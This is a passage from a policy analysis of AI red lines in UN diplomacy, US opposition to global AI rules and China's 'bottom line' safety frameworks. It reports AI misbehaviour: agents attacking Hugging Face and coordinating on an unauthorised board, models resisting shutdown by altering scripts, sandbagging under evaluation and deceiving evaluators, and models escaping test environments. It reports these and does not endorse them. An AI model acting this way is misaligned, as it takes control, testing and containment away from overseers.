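There is no sign that the United States or China blocked a proposal for red lines, so their opposition is not a convincing explanation. The United States led the first resolution, supported the second and let the fourth pass without a vote, seven months into President Trump's second term. Explicit US warnings at the UN against "global governance" of AI came after all four texts. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports one such warning from September 2026.

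The best-supported explanation for the absence of red lines is that no government sponsored them. The United States wanted a broad statement of principles, China wanted a text on capacity-building, and the negotiators of 2025 had a mandate to design two institutions. A prohibition needed a government willing to draft it and use its political influence to defend it, and none is known to have volunteered. It is also plausible that governments kept quiet because they expected objections, or that a great power was behind the retreat in paragraph 8, but the drafts do not prove either.

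### The scientific panel in 2026

The consensus on the new bodies ended in February 2026, when the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the forty panel members that the Secretary-General had recommended, with the United States and Paraguay against. The vote weakens the argument that the Assembly can act on AI only when everyone agrees, since the panel started work despite the opposition of the country with the most advanced AI industry. But a majority can appoint scientists without American cooperation far more easily than it can get American companies to comply with a prohibition.

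The panel chose Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Both had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, but the panel's mandate does not allow it to prescribe red lines.

The panel's first report took three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). UN Geneva's *AI Governance* reports that the scientists warned of "catastrophic harm" from AI acting by itself or misused by malicious people. They added that governments were adapting too slowly to keep up with the technology. A panel member told the Geneva Dialogue that the panel had documented forty governance models and sets of ethical guidelines. Few had been tested, and the companies developing the AI had usually done the testing.

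In September, the panel published a brief on the risks of misaligned AI agents, meaning agents that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It covered the attack on Hugging Face and described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Negotiators had removed an early-warning role from the panel's formal mandate, but the panel could still do something close to it because it was free to issue briefs. Such a brief could help governments define a red line on AI agents breaking into outside systems, but governments would have to propose the line themselves.

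### What governments said in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. It was the most inclusive meeting governments had held on AI until then. The UN Secretary-General raised the issue of red lines in his opening speech.

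In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres made "red lines" the second of four priorities, after safety and before capacity and transparency. He used the term more narrowly than campaigners do, to mean that AI must never strip away dignity or entrench discrimination, and that people must make the final decision in high-stakes matters such as justice, healthcare and policing. He discussed the most advanced models under safety, and asked for common baselines and common ways to verify risks. He also called for a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons, while acknowledging that the Dialogue covered only civilian AI.

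His most precise prohibition came elsewhere, in a proposed pledge on child safety, where he said that no company should allow its AI to generate sexual images of children. That rule has a clear subject, covers a specific output and makes no allowance for benefits, so it is a better example of a red line than anything he listed under that name. But it was a pledge for companies, and he did not propose a treaty to enforce it.

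#### Few takers among governments

The Dialogue's session on safe and trustworthy AI was the natural place for governments to respond. Its organisers had framed it around interoperability, or making different national rules work together. Under that framing, countries would keep different rules, whereas a red line requires at least one rule to be the same everywhere. The representative of the UN's intellectual property agency who opened the session called harmonisation "neither realistic nor entirely necessary", according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*.

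Brazil, France, Latvia and South Africa addressed the session, and none used the term "red line". Brazil came closest to proposing one when its delegate said people must retain final control over decisions that AI supports or affects. The delegate also defended each state's right to adopt its own regulations, which would make a common prohibition harder to agree on. France wanted independent evaluation of models before release and common safety standards drawn up by UN organisations. Latvia asked for shared testing methods and compatible incident reports, and South Africa asked for better coordinated and more inclusive governance.

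Governments would need some of these practical proposals to enforce a red line. A ban on AI models that help with biological weapons, for instance, depends on tests that regulators in different countries trust. But shared tests only measure what a model can do, so governments would still have to agree on which results should keep it off the market.

An adviser to the United Arab Emirates argued most clearly against a single standard, warning that it could produce a lowest common denominator and harm innovation and national interests. She preferred compatibility on selected points that matter to most countries. A short list of red lines might fit that approach, although she did not propose one. A senior official of the EU's data protection authority instead called for basic safety and ethical rules that would apply worldwide. He compared AI to civil aviation, which he said is safe because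 the same rules apply in Kabul and New York.

Another obstacle is that governments are divided over a human rights approach to AI, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), an analysis of their written statements by three legal scholars. It found no reference to human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law. The analysis concludes that universal access to AI is the one recurring theme that could lead to commitments.

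A short statement can leave out human rights without opposing them, so the division may be smaller than it looks. The division still matters, because when the Assembly came closest to a prohibition, in 2024, it relied on human rights law. Governments looking for common red lines might do better to start with uses of AI that nobody defends, such as help with chemical weapons.

#### Pressure from civil society

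Most of the explicit demands for red lines came from outside government. Before the meeting, the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) advised the Dialogue to recommend which AI practices to prohibit, and Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) said the organisation would press for clear bans in Geneva. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* reports that participants in side consultations also wanted prohibitions or moratoriums on systems fundamentally incompatible with human rights.

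Another group of organisations asked the Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, to include specific bans in the official summary. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, these would cover biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal uses of AI and AI that increases CBRN threats. The organisations cited the Assembly's 2024 resolution in support. That is a fair use of its "refrain from or cease" passage, although only some of their proposals follow from it.

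The co-chairs identified four areas of emerging convergence, and prohibitions were not among them. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four as the promise of AI for development, the need to close divides in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for international cooperation.

The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must then try to produce the "common understandings" that resolution 79/325 calls for, in time for the review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens that September. A government that wants red lines in a UN text could propose them at the Dialogue, more than four months after the Global Call's deadline, or propose a separate resolution at any time.

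## The United States: rejection of global rules

Under President Biden, the United States took part in most of the early international work on severe AI risks. It signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and the Seoul ministerial statement of May 2024. It also led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI and convened a Security Council meeting on AI, according to a UN transcript. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has repeatedly opposed international rules on AI.

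This was a large change, but the United States had never supported binding red lines for civilian AI. The Bletchley and Seoul texts created no legal obligations, and the 2024 resolution named no red lines. The Trump administration abandoned a preliminary effort among governments to agree on which risks were severe and how to measure them.

### From Paris to the Security Council

Vice President JD Vance announced the new approach at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety", according to GZERO's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists the administration's four priorities as making American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI and ensuring that workers benefit. Newsday (2025)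 reported that Vance also criticised foreign governments for "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

The United States then declined to sign the summit's statement, even though it was not legally binding. Britain also declined, but said it had its own reasons.

Vance was open to some international rules. He said the world needed "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI "rather than strangle it", as quoted in Nextgov's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (2025). R Street's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a sympathetic analysis from a free-market think tank, called this offer of partnership perhaps the most important part of the speech.

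By September the administration's language was much harder. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Security Council on 24 September 2025, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". He also objected to "global governance of AI", according to the UN's automatic transcript. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, noted that the tone differed from earlier American statements. Only a month before, the United States had let the General Assembly set up its AI panel and dialogue without asking for a vote.

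Kratsios also dismissed the main reason for the campaign. In May 2024, American officials agreed in Seoul that an AI system evading human oversight would be a severe risk. Sixteen months later, Kratsios listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the "ideological fixations" that endanger progress, according to the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*.

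### Trump's two General Assembly speeches

The day before Kratsios spoke, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead a new effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. The proposal seemed at odds with Kratsios's remarks.

The Convention bans the development of biological weapons but has no effective way to check compliance. Governments spent years negotiating a verification system, but the United States refused to support it in 2001. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) therefore describes the speech as an important political signal, whatever its technical merits. Russia called the proposal "brilliant". Verification remains technically difficult, however, because the same equipment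 can make medicines or weapons. An inspector who finds a fermenter cannot tell from the machine alone what its owner intends to grow, and AI would not remove that difficulty.

The administration did little to develop the idea in the following months. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a critical account by a specialist who has attended the Convention's meetings for 29 years, found no published plan. The United States submitted no working paper to the December 2025 talks in Geneva. Instead, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno spoke at a lunchtime event and suggested that AI could help governments complete their reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. When he turned to verification at the end, he asked for "new thinking" and did not mention AI.

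Trump proposed using AI to check whether states were making biological weapons. He did not propose any limit on what AI models could help people do, so even a successful system would not have been an AI red line. The speech still showed that he was willing to enforce an existing international prohibition, and even to involve the UN.

Trump took a different position when he returned to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He said his country would have no part in any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, which he wanted to rename "super intelligence". He compared people who warn about AI to those who, he claimed, had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, pointed out that the 2018 UN climate report Trump was referring to made no such prediction.

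| | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | A tool for enforcing a weapons ban | An industry to encourage |
| View of its dangers | "It also can be dangerous" | Every technology brings challenges, but critics exaggerate |
| International action | A US-led effort, with a possible role for the UN | Rejection of any "globalist scheme" for control |

Kratsios had rejected global governance within a day of the first speech, so the contrast is not quite a reversal. The administration already distinguished between using American AI to police other countries' weapons and letting other countries police American AI. But in 2026 Trump offered no project comparable to the biological weapons proposal, and his ridicule of the warnings made it harder for American diplomats to explore one.

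Trump repeated his opposition at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that people needed to manage carefully. This acknowledgment was a small concession after his September speech.

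### The administration's reasons

Most of the administration's stated reasons for rejecting global rules are stronger arguments against a powerful international regulator than against a short list of prohibitions.

The United States' economic argument against global rules is that regulation would slow down an enormously valuable technology. Trump told the UN General Assembly in 2026 that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", as quoted in Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). General licensing rules could delay useful products. A ban on AI helping people make nerve gas would cost the industry very little, because no legitimate business depends on it. A ban on AI systems that design their own successors would be much more expensive, since developers increasingly use AI in their research. The United States therefore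 has to make its economic argument separately for each red line.

The White House also does not want to give international organisations authority over standards that China or Russia could help shape, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House complained that many international efforts had either promoted "burdensome regulations" and "vague 'codes of conduct'" or been influenced by Chinese companies.

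This argument has some merit, since a government could use international talks to slow a competitor while continuing its own work in secret. But if the United States withdraws from governance bodies, China can more easily present itself as their leading supporter. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the Action Plan calls for countering Chinese influence in those bodies, whereas Kratsios wanted to minimise their role altogether. A prohibition that applied equally to both countries, with reliable checks, would not by itself put American companies at a disadvantage.

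In a 2025 statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the administration also called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" and said AI governance must respect national sovereignty. The sovereignty argument is a good objection to an organisation that could impose rules on states without their consent, but a weaker one to a treaty, which binds only the states that join it. The United States has accepted treaty limits before, including international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

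Kratsios added that broad regulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". The fear of concentrated control over AI is reasonable, but it also supports some red lines, such as a ban on AI-powered mass surveillance, which would take a tool of repression away from governments.

Trump's distrust of the UN extends beyond AI. In his 2025 speech he accused it of writing strongly worded letters and never following them up. "It's empty words, and empty words don't solve war," he said (Roll Call, 2025), though he also said the UN had "tremendous potential". The criticism fairly applies to the resolutions on AI, which have no means of enforcement, but it supports a stronger agreement as much as it supports having none. Governments could also negotiate outside the UN.

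Trump said in 2026 that the United States would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice, which suggests he expects existing law to deal with many of the dangers. Prosecutors can already charge a person who uses a chatbot to develop a biological weapon. They would find it harder to act against a developer whose model had a dangerous ability that nobody had yet used. The red lines campaigners want are meant to apply at that earlier stage.

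The administration's scepticism about catastrophic risk may matter more than any of these reasons. A government that thinks loss of control is science fiction has little incentive to join an agreement to prevent it, however well designed. But the administration's scepticism has limits, since in June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily let the government review new models for cybersecurity and national security risks before release.

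### Exports and Pax Silica

The administration wants other countries to cooperate with the United States by buying its technology and protecting the supply chains behind it. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, Kratsios (2025) told ministers in South Korea that America aimed to be "the global partner of choice" in AI. The policy is partly commercial, but it is also a way to set standards. If a foreign hospital or ministry builds its services on American models, the developer's choices about what those models refuse to do will affect the people who use those services, even without a treaty.

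Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, is the clearest example of the cooperation the administration prefers. In November 2026 its partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Open Magazine describes the declaration as an effort to protect critical technologies and AI supply chains (*India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*). Combs (2026) lists the signatories as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States (*UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). According to Deccan Chronicle (2026), they agreed to treat this protection as a shared endeavour (*India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*).

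Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reported that the declaration provides for five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions. The declaration mainly concerns who can obtain sensitive technology, while a red line would also limit what trusted partners do with it. An American company could fully protect its chips and model weights from theft and still release a model that helps its customers plan cyberattacks.

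All ten signatories except Qatar had also signed the Seoul ministerial statement. The United States therefore still works on AI security with many of the same governments, but on a different problem. Pax Silica currently has no limits on AI to enforce, but it might eventually help to enforce them, because countries that control advanced chips can refuse to supply a developer that breaks the rules.

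### A global regulator or a specific prohibition

The administration's record is more selective than its speeches suggest:

| Form of cooperation | The administration's response |
|---|---|
| Control of AI by a UN or other global body | Rejected repeatedly since September 2025 |
| The UN's scientific panel on AI | Voted against appointing its members in February 2026 |
| Voluntary summit declarations | Declined to sign in Paris, endorsed the one in New Delhi |
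| Verification of the ban on biological weapons | Proposed in September 2025, with no detailed plan by the end of that year |
| Work with other countries on specific harms | Still under discussion in June 2026 |
| Protection of AI supply chains | Signed a declaration with nine partners in November 2026 |

At the New Delhi summit, Kratsios said that the United States would "totally" reject global governance of AI, according to AFP's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). His government still endorsed the summit's declaration. It could do both because the declaration was voluntary and praised industry-led measures.

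In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but saw potential benefits in working with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. The administration had not yet decided how to proceed. Countries could agree on a red line in each of these areas, such as a ban on AI agents attacking power grids, but Helberg spoke only of coordination.

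Some observers see less room for agreement. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* interpreted Kratsios's speech as a rejection of all international oversight, and Axios (2025) warned that the United States might stay out of any global agreement on AI disasters. These readings are plausible because the term "global governance" could cover almost any treaty. But in these speeches Trump, Kratsios and Helberg objected to institutions and general regulation, and none of them argued that AI should be free to help build biological weapons or launch nuclear ones.

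The distinction is hardest to maintain in verification. The organisers of the Global Call want an international body to check compliance, and the administration would probably regard such a body as the centralised control it opposes. Countries could instead inspect each other. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites without a global regulator. A similar arrangement for AI would address much of the sovereignty objection, but inspectors would need access to data centres and models that governments and companies regard as highly sensitive.

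### Dissent within the United States

Trump's position does not represent the whole country, or even the whole AI industry. In *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, Roytburg (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were on their way to the UN to ask for the oversight Trump had just rejected. Their companies have an interest in rules that bind their competitors, but they would have to follow those rules too.

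Many members of Congress also want more regulation than the president does. The Senate voted against a moratorium on state AI laws, and recent bills would block dangerous models. But Congress is still divided. In September 2025, Republican Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced a bill for a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Common Dreams. State governments have regulated AI more than the federal government has.

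This dissent has so far been stronger on domestic regulation than on treaties, partly because of the Constitution. States cannot enter into treaties, so California can regulate the developers based there but cannot negotiate a mutual limit with China. Congress can pass a national prohibition over the president's veto if two-thirds of each house agree, but it cannot make the president negotiate an international one. A later president who wanted a treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate to approve it. A domestic regulator with the power to block models would make the treaty easier to carry out.

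## China's bottom-line and red-line language

Chinese leaders speak of limits on AI far more readily than American leaders do. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should build a solid "bottom line" for AI safety and keep AI under human control. Two months later, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. Chinese officials also speak of bottom lines for grain supplies and bank lending, and most of these have nothing to do with treaties. Campaigners for red lines could therefore be mistaken if they take Xi's remark as an offer to negotiate.

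### The two terms outside AI

In Chinese official writing, a red line (红线, *hongxian*) is a boundary that nobody may cross. The best known is the farmland red line (耕地红线), the minimum of 1.8 billion *mu* (120 million hectares) of arable land that the government has aimed to keep since 2006. Since 2015 the Environmental Protection Law has also provided for ecological protection red lines (生态保护红线), which planners draw on maps around wetlands, forests and other fragile areas. These lines enclose more than 30 percent of China's land.

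Inspectors can detect a breach of either line in satellite images, and local officials are accountable for it. Neither line is absolute, though. The central government can approve major national projects inside an ecological red line, so even this firm domestic rule allows some benefits to outweigh the damage, which the AI campaigners' definition of a red line would not allow.

A bottom line (底线, *dixian*) is a minimum condition that policy must protect, and it is usually vaguer than a red line. For years, officials have promised to hold the bottom line of having no systemic financial risk (不发生系统性金融风险的底线), without specifying how many bank failures would break that promise. The related term "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维) means preparing for the worst case. Weng (2025), a doctoral student at the Communist Party's Central Party School, applies it to AI in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, using the Chernobyl accident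 as a metaphor for the outcome to avoid. The paper recommends safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems, which would make a disaster less likely but would not forbid any particular kind of AI.

Chinese diplomats also use "red line" in another sense. In 2022 Xi told President Biden that Taiwan was the first red line the United States must not cross. That was a warning about China's interests, whereas an AI red line would be a rule that China also had to obey.

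### Where the terms appear in AI policy

China's strictest AI rules are about what chatbots write. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, forbid providers from generating content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, among other things. Before launching a public service that could shape opinion, a provider must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with regulators. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers assemble questions that a model should refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95 percent of them. The state set these limits itself and can keep products that violate them off the market.

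The documents on extreme risks are much softer. The table shows the main ones alongside the content rule.

| Document | Wording | What it concerns | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | 不得生成 ("must not generate") | Political security and other content | Binding on providers |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 ("ensure AI always remains under human control") | Human control | Political proposal |
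| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, September 2024 | 严守安全底线 ("strictly hold the bottom line of safety") | National security, the public interest and individual rights | Guidance |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | 安全可控 ("safe and controllable") | Safety in general | Political proposal |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | 防范失控 ("prevent loss of control") | Human control | Guidance |
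| Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | 筑牢安全底线 ("build a solid bottom line of safety") | Human control and misuse | Political statement |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Both "bottom line" phrases above | The same subjects, plus human survival | Guidance |

Most of these phrases are general principles. The 2023 Initiative, which Xi put forward, also calls for ethical guidelines and for preventing terrorists from misusing AI. *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report from the state research institute CAICT, singles out the Initiative's request that developers keep improving AI's "安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性" (safety, reliability, controllability and fairness). A developer can always claim to be improving those qualities, so noncompliance would be hard to prove.

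The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security", so a 安全底线 (*anquan* bottom line) can concern a model that escapes its developer's control or one that criticises the Communist Party. The official English title of the frameworks uses "safety", but in September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson promised to hold on to "the bottom line of security" (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). A foreign government that agreed to protect this bottom line would have to ask which meaning China intended.

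The frameworks list misuse for weapons as a risk. Version 1.0 warns that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons. Listing this risk tells developers to guard against it, but does not forbid them to release a model that gives such help.

### What the frameworks contain on loss of control

The three frameworks come from National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), a standards body that worked under the guidance of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. TC260 wrote the first version to implement Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a report by SESEC, a European standards project in China.

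Version 1.0 treated loss of control as a distant possibility. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the drafters could not rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources, replicating itself, developing self-awareness and seeking power, until it competed with humans for control. Four months before Version 1.0, the Seoul ministers, without China, had described similar behaviour as a severe risk.

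In version 2.0, the drafters added that such a change could follow a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. They also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governing principles. An expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that this principle addressed threats to human survival. According to SESEC, version 2.0 also introduced risk levels so that precautions could vary with the danger. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the party's "unwavering focus" on controlling information.

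TC260 released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. Its biggest change is to treat some of the behaviour in the earlier scenario as a defect of existing models. The framework warns that a model pursuing a goal may acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions. A box cites industry reports that some models refused to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script, while others deliberately did worse on tests once they detected that they were being evaluated. The reports also describe models breaking out of isolated test environments and into real external systems to improve their scores. The box does not name a company, but the last example closely resembles the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

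In the preface, TC260 also warned that AI was already showing signs of accelerating its own progress through "自我递归提升" (recursive self-improvement), and said people needed to watch whether the speed and direction of development would exceed their control. Unlike Anthropic, which set a numerical threshold for the same danger, TC260 gave no figure and asked only for "关注和警惕" (attention and vigilance).

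Version 3.0 also has separate sections on AI agents and on robots and other machines with AI. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, told state television that it has these sections because what an agent does online can now directly affect the physical world. An appendix sets out how to manage risks from agents. Another section describes agents that start cyberattacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task.

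TC260's priorities make this language less like a red line. In the introduction to the principles, it calls promoting innovation "第一要务" (the first priority). The framework recommends grading risks by a system's setting of use, level of intelligence and scale of use, then matching the response to the grade. That is closer to the Seoul approach of thresholds and safeguards than to a prohibition. The principles mention a bottom line twice and never use the word for red line. However, they call for research into "共识性准则" (consensus norms) on catastrophic risks from AI, which leaves open the possibility of rules shared with other countries.

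### Who has to follow them

The frameworks are not legally binding in themselves. In *China Daily*'s "Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary" (2026), Wen described version 3.0 as "not mandatory" but expected regulators to use it as a benchmark. This gives it more influence than an ordinary white paper, because Chinese companies have good reason to avoid displeasing the regulator that guided its drafting. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* classifies the first version as applying primarily to the private sector rather than to government, so it offers little protection against the state's own use of AI.

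Suppose a Chinese developer finds that its new model has disabled a shutdown script during testing. The framework identifies this as a risk, and a regulator could ask what the developer had done about it, but could not block the release under the framework alone. If the same model failed its tests on banned political content, the regulator could use the Interim Measures to stop the launch.

China has started to make its rules on agents more specific. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines under which developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In August a senior foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. Such a law could make parts of the framework legally binding, much as California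 did with companies' promises.

Testing is another weak point. An official at the internet regulator's data centre told state television that there were still gaps in routine professional testing of safety guardrails and of hidden flaws in open-source components. According to CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), version 3.0 of the framework combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. If regulators required third-party verification, the rules would go further than the state laws in California and New York.

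Better tests are already needed. The Straits Times reported that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Chinese regulators therefore have to treat escapes as a problem with Chinese models as well as American ones.

### What Chinese companies have promised

DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, but both were among the 17 companies that signed China's AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. An industry alliance linked to CAICT organised these commitments. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support safety research. A later version also commits companies to take part in international exchanges on risk, improve public understanding of AI and help narrow the global gap in AI skills.

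These promises overlap with the Seoul promises on testing and security, but include no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop. A Chinese signatory could therefore test a model thoroughly, find a severe danger and release the model anyway without clearly breaking these promises. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework does recommend a halt, but it is voluntary.

CAICT itself regards industry practice as incomplete. Its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) says that safety evaluation is becoming more difficult and that companies urgently need a systematic framework for action. The report came out thirteen months after the first commitments, which suggests that they had not yet given companies a settled way to manage the risks.

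### An AI treaty without prohibitions

China has shown it can create an international AI agreement quickly. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, at the conference where China presented its Action Plan. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of that month, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November through the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026).

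The agreement is a treaty to set up an organisation. Sun and Zhou (2026) report in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* that the treaty covers the organisation's aims, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership. The organisation's first priority will be helping countries build AI capacity through training, joint research and better access to technology. It will also match countries that need AI services with those that can supply them, and support the UN's role in AI governance.

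Sun and Zhou add that membership will not place "不必要的约束和限制" (unnecessary constraints and restrictions) on any country's AI development. The word "unnecessary" allows for constraints that members consider necessary. Still, the sentence is meant to reassure governments that joining will restrict them little, which would be an odd way to recruit members for a body intended to enforce red lines.

The organisation could later become useful for red lines if members used it to agree on tests or report incidents. Its founding aims include making AI safe, and version 3.0 of the framework names it as a platform for working toward a broadly supported global governance framework. But the United States was not among the founders, and a prohibition that did not cover American developers would leave out many of the most capable models. UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation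 a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI.

### The UN, equal access and export controls

China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, and it wants developing countries to have an equal voice and equal access. This was the theme of the General Assembly resolution it led in 2024. In *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系*, Xi (2026) asked governments to coordinate their rules and standards and to avoid "新的历史不公" (a new historical injustice) in AI. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and promised AI cooperation centres for six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League.

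Xi also tied safety to China's technology dispute with the United States. In the same point of the speech as the bottom line, he urged countries to oppose both stretching the concept of national security in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. Chinese officials use similar language about American restrictions on advanced chips. TC260 makes the connection explicit in version 3.0 by listing export controls by "个别国家" (certain countries) as a safety risk because they could cut off supplies of chips, software and services.

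The argument has some merit, because a hospital that loses access to security updates for its AI system is less safe, whoever is responsible. But export controls can also slow the spread of dangerous abilities, and a government might need them to cut off supplies to a developer that had broken an international agreement. If China refused to discuss limits on AI until chip controls ended, it would turn a safety negotiation into one about trade.

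China's support for open release would also make a red line on biological weapons especially hard to enforce. China promotes open-source AI as a way to give poorer countries access, and its developers publish many of the best open-weight models. Version 3.0 criticises closed models as hard for outsiders to audit, but it also acknowledges that users can weaken or remove the safeguards of open models and that developers cannot fix every copy.

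China was not among the first signatories when the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing in September 2026. It had also stayed out of the Seoul ministerial statement, but endorsed the broader declarations in Paris and New Delhi. This fits a preference for universal texts with few specific duties, but two absences are weak evidence, and China might equally object to joining a text that other governments had already drafted.

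At the UN Security Council on 23 September, China's ambassador Fu Cong called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight, according to Shang and Tan (2026) in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. His remarks did not commit China to any particular rule. The French foreign minister wanted countries to write common rules within the UN and set up a global governance mechanism. Russia agreed that humans must stay in control, but wanted each state to decide on its own controls. Xi's call for a global framework puts China closer to France on where governments should negotiate.

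### Readiness to negotiate or a domestic idiom

One argument for reading this language as readiness to negotiate is how much it has changed. Officials went from a speculative paragraph in 2024 to a governing principle in 2025 and then to a list of observed misbehaviour in 2026, when they could have kept repeating "safe and controllable". A standards committee that was only repeating stock phrases would not write about altered shutdown scripts and deliberately poor test results. Those behaviours also resemble ones that campaigners want governments to prohibit.

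The concern has also reached the public. CCTV News' *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), a long report on the Hugging Face attack, presented control over such agents as a problem for all countries. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua University researcher who had attended events around the UN meetings, told CCTV that demands for human control had become more specific because investigators now had real cases to study. In 2024, China accepted one precise limit when Xi and Biden agreed that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons. Xi also discussed AI guardrails with Trump in 2026.

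Zheng (2026), in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, argues that version 3.0 gives China and the United States a concrete basis for comparing how they classify risks, test models and prevent loss of control. He suggests that cooperation start with shared risk assessments and move on to warnings and emergency procedures.

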